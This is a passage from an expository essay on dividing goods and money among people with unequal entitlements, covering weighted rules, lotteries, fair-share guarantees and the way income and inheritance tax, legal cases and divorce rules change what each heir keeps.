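Moulin, in *Rationing a Commodity Along Fixed Paths*, studied rules that fix in advance how the shares grow and let people stop when they have enough. Under the weighted rule, which is one of these, Anna gets three hours for every two of Ben's and one of Clara's. Moulin (2017), in *One-dimensional mechanism design*, constructed a rule that can start from any benchmark division and makes people's gains from it as equal as possible. With the proportional split as the benchmark, Ben and Clara would each get five of Anna's spare hours.

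| Rule | Anna (needs 20) | Ben (needs 30) | Clara (needs 30) | Can a false demand pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to weights | 30 | 20 | 10 | No |
| min(d_i, λ w_i) | 20 | 26.7 | 13.3 | No |
| Equal gains from the proportional split | 20 | 25 | 15 | No |
| Fixed order | 20 | 30 | 10 | No |
| Proportional to stated demands | 15 | 22.5 | 22.5 | Yes |

We therefore can't use honesty to decide who should get Anna's spare hours. I think the weighted rule has the strongest case if the weights are shares of ownership. Once Anna has taken her 20 hours, Ben and Clara have rights to the remaining 40 in the ratio 2 to 1. Splitting the spare hours equally makes more sense if we regard them as a gift from Anna to the other two.

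People also have to see that honesty is in their interest, which can be hard to tell from a formula. For goods that come in whole units, Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2019), in *All Sequential Allotment Rules Are Obviously Strategy-Proof*, replaced the formula with a series of simple questions. In our example the heirs start from 30, 20 and 10 hours, and each says in turn whether they want more, fewer or the same. Anna wants fewer, and Ben and Clara want more. One hour then moves from Anna to Ben or Clara, and the questions continue until she wants to keep what she has. After ten moves she has 20 hours, Ben 27 and Clara 13. An honest answer can only move Anna towards the amount she wants, while any other answer leaves her where she is or moves her away. None of the heirs has to work out what the others might say.

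Computers routinely use the weighted rule. In Linux, an operating system that many servers run, an administrator can give each group of programs a weight from 1 to 10,000, with 100 as the default. The system divides processor time in proportion to the weights, but only among groups that currently have work to do. If three groups have weights of 300, 200 and 100 and the first needs only a third of the processor's time, the other two share the remaining two thirds in the ratio 2 to 1, as Ben and Clara do. Nobody has to report a demand, because the system detects which programs are ready to run. A program could appear busy by doing pointless work, but it would gain no useful time. A group that is idle in the morning doesn't get those hours back in the afternoon, which would be a more serious problem among three co-owners than among programs.

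### Shares that are too small to use

If value is convex, each extra unit is worth more than the one before. The inequality used to prove that the proportional split meets everybody's guarantee under concave value then reverses, so v(wE) is at most w v(E). For example, if all three heirs have v(x) = x², with x in tens of thousands of euros, the whole €120,000 is worth 144 to each of them.

| Heir | Value that weighted proportionality requires | Value of the proportional share |
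|---|---|---|
| Anna | 72 | 36 |
| Ben | 48 | 16 |
| Clara | 24 | 4 |

No other split of the money works either, because each heir needs at least the fraction √w_i of it for the guarantee to hold. That is 71 per cent for Anna, 58 per cent for Ben and 41 per cent for Clara, which adds up to about 170 per cent.

Weighted envy also changes direction. Clara, who has the smallest entitlement, now envies Anna, because she values her own share at 24 per unit of her weight and Anna's at 72 per unit of Anna's weight. A split of about €50,130, €40,930 and €28,940 removes all weighted envy, but gives each heir only 35 per cent of the value that weighted proportionality requires. *Beyond Cake Cutting* makes the same point about two people with equal rights and strongly convex values. An equal split leaves neither envious, but each values their own share at less than half of the whole.

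Value is convex when a person needs a lot of something before it becomes useful. *Beyond Cake Cutting* gives the example of company shares, whose value to one owner may jump when she holds more than half of them. In the extreme case, a share below some threshold is worth nothing. Feige and Tennenholtz mention a video stream that needs a minimum bandwidth, and a file that needs storage space equal to its size. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara each have a computing job that takes the server's full 120 minutes tonight. The proportional split gives them 60, 40 and 20 minutes, so none of them can finish.

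### Drawing lots and taking turns

The heirs can instead draw lots for the whole server, with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If we measure the value of a lottery by its average, as is usual, person i's chance is worth

w_i v_i(E) + (1 − w_i) v_i(0) = w_i v_i(E)

This is what weighted proportionality requires, and it holds for any value functions. The lottery is also free of weighted envy ex ante, since each person values everyone's chance, including their own, at v_i(E) per unit of weight.

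If value is convex for everybody, no rule can do better for all of them than a lottery for the whole amount E in which person i wins with probability w_i. Convexity means that a share x is worth at most the fraction x/E of the whole to the person who gets it. In any division these fractions add up to at most 1, so no rule can raise one person's average above w_i of the whole without pushing somebody else's below theirs. With concave value, the lottery is worse than a certain proportional share. Under the square root function, with money counted in units of €10,000, Clara's one-in-six chance of €120,000 is worth 0.58 on average, while a certain €20,000 is worth 1.41.

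If the division repeats, the heirs can take turns. Over six nights Anna gets the server three times, Ben twice and Clara once, for example in the order Anna, Ben, Anna, Clara, Anna, Ben. Everybody is then certain to get their share of nights. They might still draw lots for the order, because Clara would rather not always wait until the fourth night. Turns don't work for somebody whose job must finish by tomorrow morning.

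The lottery can also waste time. If Anna's job takes 60 minutes, Ben's 40 and Clara's 20, a draw for the whole server serves only one of them, while the proportional split serves all three. In most groups, some members need the whole amount and others need only part of it.

### A fair share for people with different needs

Feige and Tennenholtz start from an example in which two people have equal rights to 2 gigabytes of storage. One has a 1-gigabyte file to store and the other has a 2-gigabyte file. Giving each person 1 gigabyte is enough for the first but useless to the second. Tossing a coin for all the storage gives each of them a one-in-two chance of storing their file.

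One might let each person choose the method half the time, which makes the equal split and the coin toss equally likely. The small file is then stored with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and the large one with probability 1/4. Feige and Tennenholtz instead use the equal split with probability 1/3 and the coin toss with probability 2/3. This stores the small file with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 and the large one with probability 1/3.

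They reach these numbers by defining a fair share for each person. Imagine that everybody had the same value function as you, and that the group used whichever lottery gave all its members the highest equal average value. That average is your fair share. In symbols it is

t_i = (1/n) × the largest possible value of v_i(a_1) + … + v_i(a_n)

where the amounts a_1 to a_n add up to at most E. The group would cut the good into these amounts and hand them out at random.

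If two people both had the small file, both could store it, so the small file's owner has a fair share of 1. If both had the large file, only one could store it, so the large file's owner has a fair share of 1/2. The probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 therefore give each owner two thirds of their fair share. Under the same definition, the fair share is the value of an equal part, v(E/n), when value is concave, and one nth of the value of the whole when value is convex. In an intermediate case, three people each need 50 of the 120 minutes on a server. Only two of the three jobs fit, so each person's fair share is two thirds of the value of finishing.

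Two thirds is the most that any rule can promise both file owners. For n people, the limit is n/(2n − 1). To see why, suppose one person needs only 1/n of the good and the other n − 1 people each need all of it. The first has a fair share of 1 and the others have 1/n each. Only one of the n people can be served at a time, so the probabilities of serving them add up to at most 1. If everybody gets a fraction ρ of their fair share, then

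ρ + (n − 1)ρ/n ≤ 1

and hence ρ ≤ n/(2n − 1). This is 2/3 for two people, 3/5 for three and 10/19 for ten, and it never falls to 1/2.

Feige and Tennenholtz also found a procedure that always reaches this limit:

1. Each person says how she would cut the good into n parts. Some parts may be empty.
2. The organiser sorts all n² parts into 2n − 1 boxes. No box may contain two parts from the same person or more than E in total.
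3. The organiser draws one box at random, and each person gets the amount that her part in that box states.

In the storage example, the owner of the small file cuts the 2 gigabytes into 1 and 1, and the owner of the large file cuts them into 2 and 0. The organiser puts the 2 in one box and each 1 in a box of its own. The small file then has two chances in three of being stored, and the large file has one.

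Each person gets each of her parts with probability 1/(2n − 1). If she cuts the good in the way that is best for her, her n parts are worth n t_i in total, so she receives n t_i/(2n − 1) on average, as promised.

The difficult step is to show that 2n − 1 boxes are always enough. Put each of the n − 1 largest parts in its own box, and let s be the size of the largest part that remains. Then fill the other n boxes one person at a time, placing that person's largest remaining part in the emptiest box, the second largest in the next emptiest, and so on. The totals in these n boxes never differ by more than s. If one of them overflowed, it would hold more than E and the other n − 1 would each hold more than E − s, for a total of more than nE − (n − 1)s. But all the parts together add up to nE, and the n − 1 largest take up at least (n − 1)s of that, so the n boxes contain at most nE − (n − 1)s.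 Therefore no box overflows.

This procedure also gives nobody a reason to lie. The number of boxes is fixed in advance, so nothing that other people report can change anyone's chances, and each person only has to find the cut she likes best. She doesn't have to reveal her value function or judge lotteries by their average value. In an example from Feige and Tennenholtz, a good has size 4, and somebody values a part of size 1 at 1 and a part of size 2 at 2. Four parts of size 1 have the same total value as parts of sizes 1, 1, 2 and 0, but the procedure lets her choose the second cut if she prefers to have a chance at either size.

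Some of the good can go to waste, as 1 gigabyte does when the organiser draws one of the small file's boxes. If the organiser simply gave the remainder to somebody, people would have a reason to change their cuts in the hope of getting it. Feige and Tennenholtz avoid this by picking one person at random beforehand, ignoring her report, and treating her as if she had asked for the whole good. She gets whatever the others leave in the box. Feige and Tennenholtz prove that everybody still gets at least n/(2n − 1) of their fair share, as long as having more of the good never makes anyone worse off.

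Giving everyone the same fraction of their fair share can cause waste. Suppose two people with equal rights share 120 minutes. One gains equally from every minute, and the other needs only 30 to finish a job. The first person's fair share is the value of 60 minutes, and the second's is the value of finishing the job. An efficient division gives them 90 minutes and 30, so the first gets 1.5 times her fair share and the second gets exactly his. To make the fractions equal, they would have to leave 30 minutes unused, which helps nobody. I would therefore treat the fair share as a minimum and let people get more.

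Feige and Tennenholtz describe a simpler method for computer time, taken from their earlier work. People come up in random order. Each divides the remaining time into as many parts as there are people left, including themselves, and gets one part at random. If a job finishes early, the unused minutes go back into the time left to divide. This works well if all the jobs are small. But if two of three people need 40 minutes and the third needs all 120, the third has to come first and then draw the part with all 120 minutes. The chance of that is one in nine, compared with one in five using the boxes.

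### When the entitlements are unequal

Feige and Tennenholtz propose two ways to include weights. In the "unanimity" version, we again imagine that everybody shares person i's value function, and look for the lottery that makes people's average values proportional to their weights and as high as possible. In the "optimistic" version, person i imagines choosing any lottery over amounts that gives her w_i E on average and never more than E, and her fair share is the average value of the best one. For example, suppose Clara is entitled to 20 of the 120 minutes and her job takes 30. Her best lottery gives her 30 minutes with probability 2/3, so her fair share is two thirds of the value of finishing, although 20 certain minutes would be worth nothing to her.

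Suppose Dora is entitled to two thirds of the server's time and Emil to one third. Dora's job takes 60 of the 120 minutes, and Emil's takes all 120. On either definition, Dora's fair share is 1, because her 80 minutes are more than enough, and Emil's is 1/3. Only one of them can finish. To give both the same fraction ρ of their fair shares, we serve Dora with probability ρ and Emil with probability ρ/3. These add up to 1 when ρ = 3/4, so Dora finishes with probability 3/4 and Emil with probability 1/4.

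Both can object to this compromise. Emil would have one chance in three in a weighted draw for the whole server, and he may ask why he should lose a quarter of that because Dora's job is shorter than his. Dora can reply that the proportional split gives her 80 minutes, which is enough to finish for certain, so any lottery takes something away from her. No rule can satisfy both, because the chances they claim, 1 and 1/3, add up to more than 1. If Dora owns 80 minutes, I find her argument stronger, because Emil has no more right to her minutes than a neighbour would. If she and Emil own the server together and have never divided its time, the compromise looks better, since each gives up a quarter of what they could ask for.

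Feige and Tennenholtz left the best general guarantee for unequal weights to future work. For the optimistic version their own method gives the answer, which is one half. They prove this for equal weights, and the proof needs only a small change:

1. Write each person's ideal lottery as N tickets, each naming an amount, so that drawing one ticket at random reproduces the lottery. Clara's lottery, for instance, becomes two tickets for 30 minutes to every blank one.
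2. Person i's tickets add up to at most N w_i E. Since the weights add up to 1, all the tickets together come to at most NE, however unequal the weights are.
3. Put the N largest tickets in N separate boxes, and the rest in another N boxes by the same method as before. The same calculation shows that no box overflows.
4. Draw one of the 2N boxes at random. Everybody gets a ticket from their ideal lottery half of the time, which gives them half of their fair share.

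No rule can guarantee everyone more than half of their fair share in every case. Suppose Dora's job takes 80 minutes and Emil's takes 41. Dora's fair share is 1 and Emil's is 40/41, but the two jobs take 121 minutes together, so they can't both be finished. If both get a fraction ρ of their fair share, then ρ(1 + 40/41) is at most 1, so ρ is at most 41/81, or 50.6 per cent. If Emil's job takes only a second more than his 40 minutes, the limit is even closer to half.

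This proof doesn't carry over to the unanimity version, because a person with a large entitlement can then have a fair share that takes more than w_i of the good. With square-root value, Anna's fair share would be €77,143 instead of €60,000, because that amount gives her three times as much value as Clara. If other people's value functions led to equally large demands, the tickets could add up to more than NE. The heirs can still pick one of the n heirs at random and use the division that would be ideal if everybody shared that person's value function. This guarantees each person 1/n of their fair share, which is half for two people but only a tenth for ten.

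### What a rule can promise without a lottery

Some groups will not accept a lottery. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2020), in *Guarantees in Fair Division*, study how much a rule can guarantee each person regardless of the others' preferences. When people have equal rights to a single good and more of it is never worse, the most a rule can guarantee is the value of an equal part, v(E/n), where E is the total amount, n is the number of people and v is the person's value function. No rule can guarantee more because, if everyone had the same value function, someone would have to get E/n or less. A person who needs more than an equal part is therefore guaranteed nothing of value.

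They also give an example in which it is impossible to meet even a modest promise, that each person gets at least the value they could secure if everyone had their preferences. Ann and Bob must share 10 hours of some activity, with none left undone. Ann's value for x hours is x(12 − x), so she would like to do 6. Bob's is x(x − 6), so he would like to do either none or a lot. If Ann divided the time between two people like herself, she would give each 5 hours, worth 35. Bob would divide it into 0 and 10 hours, and the worse share is worth 0 to him. For Bob to get a value of at least 0, he must do no hours or at least 6. Ann then does either 10 hours, worth 20, or at most 4, worth at most 32, both less than 35.

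Aziz and colleagues study the same question for several goods at once, with equal entitlements and no lotteries. Their benchmark is the maximin share, the most a person can be sure of if she divides all the goods into n bundles, one for each person, and gets the worst one. They show that no rule can guarantee everybody more than 1/n of this share. Suppose n people divide n goods. The first person values any good at 1/n if she gets at least an nth of it, and the others value any whole good at 1 and a part at nothing. Everybody's maximin share is 1, because the first person could put an nth of every good in each bundle and the others could put one whole good in each. But if everybody is to get something, the other n − 1 people must each get a whole good, which leaves the first person one good, worth 1/n to her.

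Aziz and colleagues also give a method that guarantees each person 1/(2n − 1) of their maximin share, if more is never worse. It first takes any good that is enough on its own to give somebody this fraction, cuts it into the smallest sufficient pieces, and gives them to as many people as it can. It then puts the remaining small goods in a bag one at a time until somebody thinks the bag is worth the required fraction and takes it. Because every good is small, a bag is worth at most 2/(2n − 1) of the maximin share to anybody still waiting. If all the goods are small from the start, then after n − 1 bags the last person still has at least 1 − 2(n − 1)/(2n − 1) = 1/(2n − 1) left. For up to three people whose values have a simple threshold for each good, Aziz and colleagues reach the limit of 1/n, and they conjecture that this is possible for any number of people.

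The guarantee shrinks quickly as the group grows. For ten people it is 1/19, whereas the lottery of Feige and Tennenholtz guarantees ten people 10/19. The fractions have different benchmarks and come from different problems, so they aren't strictly comparable, but much of the difference comes from not allowing lotteries.

With a single good, an equal split never causes envy but can waste almost everything. Aziz and colleagues found a fast test for whether some division is both envy-free and efficient, for value functions made up of straight-line segments and jumps. The test lists the amounts where somebody's value function jumps or bends. It then finds the largest amount b on the list for which the good is big enough to give everybody the smallest share they value as much as b. It gives out those shares, then divides any remainder without letting anybody reach the next amount on the list.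 A division that is both envy-free and efficient exists only if this one is efficient.

Suppose three people with equal rights share 120 minutes, and their jobs take 20, 50 and 100 minutes. The test gives b = 50, so the two shorter jobs are served and 50 minutes are left over, too few for the third job. Nobody envies anybody, and nobody can gain without somebody else losing, so the test succeeds. Now suppose the jobs take 20, 80 and 80 minutes. Serving all three would take 180 minutes, so the test stops at b = 20 and serves only the shortest job. The remaining 100 minutes are enough for one of the long jobs, but the person with the other long job would then envy its owner. No envy-free division is efficient here unless those two people toss a coin.

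### Is it fair if somebody ends up with nothing?

A right to one sixth of something is not obviously the same as a one-in-six chance of getting all of it. After the draw, two of the three heirs have nothing. If Clara wins, she gets everything despite having the smallest entitlement, and Anna, who was entitled to half, gets nothing. That division would be hard to defend if the executor had simply chosen it.

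When all three jobs need the whole night, the lottery is at least as good for everybody as the proportional split, both before and after the draw. Anna's proportional share is 60 minutes, in which she can't finish anything, so she is no worse off if she loses the draw. Under the lottery, one of the three finishes.

This reply doesn't work when a smaller share is worth something. With v(x) = x², an heir who loses the draw gives up money she could have spent, so the case for the lottery rests on the chances people had beforehand. Clara's chance is worth 24 on average, compared with 4 for a certain €20,000, so she ought to prefer the lottery if she goes by average value. She may still refuse it, because a person can get more and more out of each extra euro and hate gambling. Feige and Tennenholtz therefore separate the value of an amount from a person's attitude to lotteries. If Clara refuses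 the draw, the average of 24 doesn't describe what she wants.

Clara doesn't have to join the lottery. She can take her €20,000, and Anna and Ben can draw lots for the other €100,000 with chances of 3/5 and 2/5. Anna's chance is then worth 60 on average and Ben's 40, compared with 36 and 16 for their proportional shares. Their chances would have been worth 72 and 48 if Clara had joined, but they are still much better off than with a split.

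Broome defends lotteries as fair, not only as a way to raise the average. If several people have claims to something that only one can have, he thinks a chance of getting it partly satisfies a claim, as a substitute. This fits his view that we shouldn't ignore weaker claims. Always giving the server to Anna because her claim is the strongest would ignore Ben's and Clara's. A critic can answer that a chance satisfies nothing once the draw is lost, and that Ben then ends up with no more than if Anna had simply taken the server. I think Broome's view is more convincing before the draw than after it, though the loser at least knows that nobody decided against him.

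If the heirs can pay each other, they may not need luck. Suppose a full night on the server is worth €240 to Anna and less to the others. She can take the night and pay Ben €80 and Clara €40, their weighted shares of the €240. This leaves her with a benefit of €120. Everybody is then certain to get at least their weighted share of what the night is worth to them. But this relies on Anna to say honestly what the night is worth to her, and she pays less if she names a lower figure.

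## When tax changes what each recipient keeps

Clara has taken her €20,000, and Anna and Ben have €100,000 left to divide in the ratio 3 to 2, so their weights are now 60 and 40 per cent. Suppose the money is in the aunt's pension account, and whoever withdraws it pays income tax on it. An amount x is then worth x to an heir, minus the extra tax it causes. If T_i(y) is the tax that person i pays on an income of y, and y_i is the person's income from other sources, then

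v_i(x) = x − [T_i(y_i + x) − T_i(y_i)]

If person i pays tax at a flat rate t_i, receiving x adds t_i x to their tax, and they keep v_i(x) = (1 − t_i)x. This is linear, and the slope can differ from person to person.

Under most income taxes, the marginal rate (the rate on the next euro) rises from one income bracket to the next, as the Senate Budget Committee's *Explanation of the Bill* describes for the US federal tax. Suppose the rate is 20 per cent on income up to €50,000 and 40 per cent above that, and Ben earns €20,000 a year. He keeps 80 cents of each of the first €30,000 he inherits and 60 cents of each euro after that. He would therefore keep €30,000 of a €40,000 payment and €66,000 of the whole €100,000. Because the value to him is concave, his proportional share of €40,000 is worth more to him than 40 per cent of the value of the whole (€26,400). If the account can pay him €20,000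 in each of two years, he stays in the lower bracket and keeps €32,000 in total.

In some tax systems, the marginal rate rises and then falls. In England, people gradually lose their tax-free allowance on income between £100,000 and £125,140, so they pay 60 per cent on that slice and 45 per cent above it. The amount a recipient keeps is then not a concave function of the amount they receive, so the proof that the proportional split meets everybody's guarantee no longer applies.

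Tax is documented, unlike enjoyment, so Ben can't just say that money does little for him. Anna can ask for his tax return. A euro after tax also buys the same for both of them if prices are the same, so comparing what the money is worth to each of them is less arbitrary than comparing their enjoyment.

### Splitting before tax and splitting after it

Suppose Anna's country has a flat tax of 40 per cent and Ben's has one of 20 per cent. Splitting the €100,000 in proportion before tax (the gross split) leaves Anna €36,000 and Ben €32,000. She was meant to get 50 per cent more than Ben, but she keeps only 12.5 per cent more.

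For the net amounts to be in the ratio 60 to 40, the gross payments must be proportional to w_i/(1 − t_i), where w_i is each person's entitled share and t_i is their tax rate. The formula gives 0.6/0.6 = 1 for Anna and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for Ben, so Anna gets two thirds of the money before tax and Ben gets one third. Raising a payment so that a certain amount is left after tax is called grossing up.

| Split | Anna receives | Anna keeps | Ben receives | Ben keeps | Total tax |
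|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60:40 before tax | €60,000 | €36,000 | €40,000 | €32,000 | €32,000 |
| 60:40 after tax | €66,667 | €40,000 | €33,333 | €26,667 | €33,333 |

The gross split meets weighted proportionality exactly. Anna would keep €60,000 after tax if she received the whole sum, and Ben would keep €80,000. Their guarantees are 60% and 40% of those amounts, or €36,000 and €32,000, which is what the gross split leaves them. The split is also weighted envy-free, as the proportional split always is when value is linear. It is not weighted equitable, because Anna keeps €60,000 per unit of weight and Ben keeps €80,000.

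Under the net split, both keep €66,667 per unit of weight, as weighted equitability requires, but Ben is €5,333 short of his guarantee. He also has weighted envy, because he would keep €53,333 of Anna's payment, or €88,889 per unit of her weight.

Ben can point out that he loses €5,333 so that Anna can gain €4,000, and the other €1,333 goes to the tax office. The net split also makes his share depend on changes in Anna's life that have nothing to do with him. If her tax rate rose to 50 per cent, he would keep only about €23,500. And if they both lived in one country with a progressive tax, Anna would pay the higher rate because she earned more, so Ben would be offsetting a difference that the tax is meant to create. How to tax people with different incomes is a separate question, but Ben didn't set the rates, so he needn't compensate Anna for them.

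Anna's case is stronger if the two agreed on what each would keep after tax. Companies that send staff abroad often promise them the same after-tax pay they would have had at home, and few people think the employee in the high-tax country is getting too much.

### Paying the person who keeps more of it

Every euro that goes to Anna instead of Ben costs 20 cents in extra tax. If the account pays all €100,000 to Ben, he keeps €80,000 after tax. He can then give Anna €48,000 and have €32,000 left. These amounts are in the ratio 60 to 40, and both heirs have 20 per cent more than under the net split.

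Ben has little reason to agree to these terms, because the gross split gives him the same €32,000 without any trouble. The arrangement produces €12,000 more than the gross split, and the heirs have to divide that gain, as the musicians Teresa and David had to divide theirs. If they share it equally, Anna has €42,000 in total and Ben €38,000. If they share it by their weights, she has €43,200 and he has €36,800.

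The gain can vanish under a progressive tax. If both heirs live in the country with brackets of 20 and 40 per cent, and Anna already earns more than €50,000, the gross split leaves her €36,000 and Ben €30,000, a total of €66,000. Paying everything to Ben also leaves €66,000, because the gross split already uses up the €30,000 he can receive at the low rate. For the same reason, a net split does not reduce the total here. Gross payments of €66,000 to Anna and €34,000 to Ben leave them €39,600 and €26,400.

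The law often blocks the arrangement. In *Lucas v. Earl* (1930), the US Supreme Court taxed a man on his whole salary despite his valid contract to share it with his wife. If €60,000 of the account already belongs to Anna, a tax office can likewise tax her on it whichever bank account the money goes to, and it may treat Ben's payment to her as a gift. English law lets heirs redirect an inheritance within two years of the death, and taxes it as if the deceased had made that choice. But section 142 of the Inheritance Tax Act 1984 excludes heirs who redirect their share in return for money, as Anna would be doing.

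Deciding who gets which asset is usually safer. The Financial Planning Association (2023), a body for US financial advisers, gives the example of a parent with $500,000 in a tax-deferred retirement account and $500,000 in an ordinary account. In the example, the two heirs pay income tax on withdrawals from the retirement account but no tax on the ordinary one. One heir expects a marginal rate of 43 per cent and the other 24 per cent. If each gets half of both accounts, the heir with the higher rate keeps $392,500 and the other keeps $440,000.

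The alternative gives the whole retirement account to the heir with the lower rate, and uses the ordinary account to compensate the other:

1. Value the retirement account at a rate halfway between the two, 33.5 per cent. This makes it worth $332,500.
2. Add the ordinary account, for a total of $832,500, and give each heir half of that, $416,250.
3. The heir with the 24 per cent rate takes the retirement account and $83,750 from the ordinary one. The other heir takes the remaining $416,250.

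The heir with the lower rate pays $120,000 in tax and keeps $463,750. Each heir is $23,750 better off than with half of each account. Because they value the retirement account differently, both can get more than half of the whole by their own estimate, just as heirs can when one wants the river and the other the road.

T. Rowe Price (2023), an investment company, describes the same method and recommends it for heirs whose tax rates are far apart. It also reports, citing estate lawyers, that most people think it fair to split everything equally and ignore the tax. This is secondhand evidence rather than a survey, but under the method heirs give up the equal split only if they gain by it. The heir who takes the retirement account bears a risk. If her tax rate turns out to be 43 per cent after all, she keeps $368,750, which is $23,750 less than she would have kept from half of each account.

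In England, an executor can make such exchanges if the heirs concerned consent, even when the will is silent. A will can also remove the need for their consent. The Law Society of Tasmania's *Part I* (2026), an article by the solicitor Greg Russo, recommends a clause that lets executors allocate particular assets without it. In one of its examples, Joni leaves her estate equally to a niece and a charity. The executor can give the charity the shares that carry the most capital gains tax, which the charity may not have to pay, and give the niece assets with little or no tax. Russo warns that Australian authorities can challenge artificial arrangements designed mainly to avoid tax. Dividing the assets fairly in a way that reduces the tax is easier to defend than passing a payment through Ben's account for a day.

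### A charity and a taxed heir

The English courts have had to decide whether to split the residue, which is what remains of an estate after debts, costs and specific gifts, gross or net. Inheritance tax is normally 40 per cent, but charities and spouses don't pay it. Under section 41 of the Inheritance Tax Act, none of the tax on the residue may fall on an exempt share, whatever the terms of the will.

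Suppose a will divides £1,000,000 equally between a charity and a nephew. In *Re Benham's Will Trusts* (1995), the deputy judge, Robert Gray, listed three ways to do this:

| Method | Charity | Nephew after tax | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares before tax | £500,000 | £300,000 | £200,000 |
| Equal shares after tax | £375,000 | £375,000 | £250,000 |
| Pay £200,000 of tax first, then divide equally | £400,000 | £400,000 | £200,000 |

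For the second row, let c be the charity's share. The nephew needs c/0.6 before tax to keep c, so c + c/0.6 = £1,000,000 and c = £375,000. His share before tax is £625,000.

Gray ruled out the third method under section 41 because it makes the charity bear half of the tax. He chose the second. According to *IHTM26171*, part of the internal manual of HMRC, the British tax authority, he took Jane Benham's will to mean that the listed beneficiaries, some of them charities, should receive the stated proportions after tax. The only lawful way to do that was to gross up the taxed shares.

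In *Re Ratcliffe* (1999), Mr Justice Blackburne chose the first method. Mrs Ratcliffe had left half of her residue to two people and half to four charities, after payment of her debts and "testamentary expenses", which include inheritance tax. He held that she had simply directed an equal division of the residue, so the taxed half had to bear its own tax. He couldn't see why Gray had been so sure that Jane Benham wanted everyone to end up with the same amount, and he didn't think her case laid down a principle.

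The High Court took the same view in *Sharas Alexander Changizi v Pamela Kathleen Changizi & Anor* (2025). The law firm Withers believes this is the first case on the question since *Ratcliffe* (*Who pays inheritance tax in the UK when some shares are exempt*, 2025). A father left a third of his English residue to his wife and the rest to their four children. Three of the children then signed their shares over to their mother, who was exempt as his widow. This gave her five sixths and left the fourth child, Sharas, with one sixth. The will required the trustees to pay the tax before dividing the residue, and Sharas argued that the tax should fall on the estate as a whole. Judge Jarman ruled that the mother's share could bear none of it, so Sharas had to bear it all. The executors put his share at about £300,000 and the tax on the estate, with interest, at about £139,000.

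*Ratcliffe* gives the same result as the gross split between Anna and Ben. The nephew would keep £600,000 if he inherited everything, and the charity would keep £1,000,000. Under *Ratcliffe*, each gets half of that amount. Equal net shares would give the nephew £75,000 more and the charity £125,000 less. The £50,000 difference goes to extra tax, which the person who wrote the will is unlikely to have wanted.

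Someone who writes "in equal shares" in a will may be surprised that one share comes out at £300,000 and the other at £500,000. Under English law, a person who wants the recipients to keep equal amounts after tax can say so in the will. HMRC's *IHTM26172* tells staff to treat wording like Mrs Ratcliffe's as the common case, and gives a model of the unusual clause that leads to grossing up, which declares that all the shares are to be "of equal net value".

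In practice, the nephew would keep a little more. The first £325,000 of an estate is usually free of inheritance tax, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the rate falls to 36 per cent when at least a tenth of the net estate goes to charity. At that rate, and ignoring the tax-free amount, he would keep £320,000 under the first method. Equal net shares would be about £390,000 each.

### Pensions, savings and support after a divorce

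Tax can also differ between assets. Suppose a couple in England who are to share equally have a pension fund and savings, each worth £200,000. If the husband keeps the pension and the wife takes the savings, their shares are equal before tax, but he still has to pay tax on his and she has already paid it on hers.

*A Guide to the Treatment of Pensions on Divorce* (2024), by the Pension Advisory Group of judges, lawyers and pension experts, gives the usual correction for tax. A retired person can normally take a quarter of a pension fund free of tax and pays income tax on the rest. A basic-rate taxpayer therefore pays 20 per cent of three quarters, which is 15 per cent of the fund. A higher-rate taxpayer pays 40 per cent of three quarters, which is 30 per cent of the fund.

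The husband's pension is therefore worth £170,000 or £140,000 after tax. To make the net amounts equal, the wife would pay him £15,000 in the first case, leaving £185,000 each, or £30,000 in the second, leaving £170,000 each. The guide's range of 15 to 30 per cent is a starting point, and the deduction can be lower for a pensioner whose income is so small that the tax-free allowance covers much of it. According to the guide, some experts also reduce the adjustment because the wife may have to pay tax on what her savings earn.

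Some lawyers deduct more because they consider money now more useful than a pension later. The guide calls this an adjustment for "utility" and suggests that it is often zero and at most 25 per cent. It also says that the older practice of deducting 20 to 40 per cent to cover everything has no formal mathematical basis. The case for a utility adjustment weakens as the couple get closer to retirement. The difference between the two kinds of money has also shrunk because people can now often cash in their pension funds once they reach the minimum age.

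All this assumes that £200,000 is the right value before tax. For a pension that promises a fixed income for life, the scheme's quoted value is often much too low. The guide's example is a husband with a pension of £30,000 a year and a quoted value of £500,000. To give both spouses the same income, a court has to transfer 60 per cent of the pension. He keeps £12,000 a year, and his wife's £300,000 buys her only £12,000 a year on the open market. Together they lose £6,000 a year. According to the guide, the loss is smaller after tax because the wife can use her own tax-free allowance. If neither has any other income and the allowance is £12,570, he would have paid £3,486 in tax on the £30,000, while neither pays any on £12,000, so the loss is about £2,500 a year.

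American courts disagree about whether to count tax that nobody owes yet when they divide property in a divorce. Property usually passes between divorcing spouses without a taxable gain, according to the IRS's *A change in marital status affects tax filing*, so the tax arises only if the new owner sells. The law firm McLane Middleton explains in *The Tax Consequences Conundrum in Valuing Assets in a Divorce* that a New Hampshire court may count it only if the settlement requires a taxable sale or transfer, or one is certain to follow shortly. Pennsylvania's highest court was also wary in *Hovis v. Hovis* (1988), where it overturned a judge's 10 per cent deduction for possible tax on a pension and some stock. But the state's Divorce Code now requires courts to consider tax that "need not be immediate and certain", as the law firm MacElree Harvey reports.

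The New Hampshire rule avoids guesswork about the tax on a house that the owner may never sell. It works badly for pensions, because their owners will nearly always pay some tax eventually. A court could instead count the tax but reduce the amount to reflect the delay. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, a tax bill of €50,000 due in twenty years is equivalent to about €27,700 today.

Regular support payments between former spouses, which Americans call alimony, used to be a lawful version of the arrangement between Anna and Ben. The payer deducted them from taxable income and the recipient paid tax on them. In an example from Next Avenue's *How Tax Reform Could Radically Change Divorce*, a payment of $10,000 a month cost the payer $5,000 after tax and left the recipient $7,000, so the tax office in effect contributed the $2,000 difference.

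Congress ended the alimony deduction in 2017 for new agreements. According to the House bill, quoted by Next Avenue, the deduction amounted to a "divorce subsidy" because divorced couples could often get a better tax result than married ones. Taxpayers also deducted more alimony than they declared as income, $12.6 billion against $10.5 billion in 2016, according to the Tax Foundation, a research group. Many divorce experts told the news agency AP, in *The Latest*, that the change would make negotiations harder and leave recipients with less. The arithmetic in Next Avenue's example supports them. The payer would now have to give up $7,000 to leave the recipient as well off as before, and if he gives up only $5,000, the recipient loses $2,000.

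These are the federal rules in 2026, from the IRS's *Topic no. 452, Alimony and separate maintenance*:

- Under an agreement made before 2019, the payer generally deducts alimony and the recipient pays tax on it.
- Under an agreement made after 2018, the payer can't deduct it and the recipient doesn't pay tax on it.
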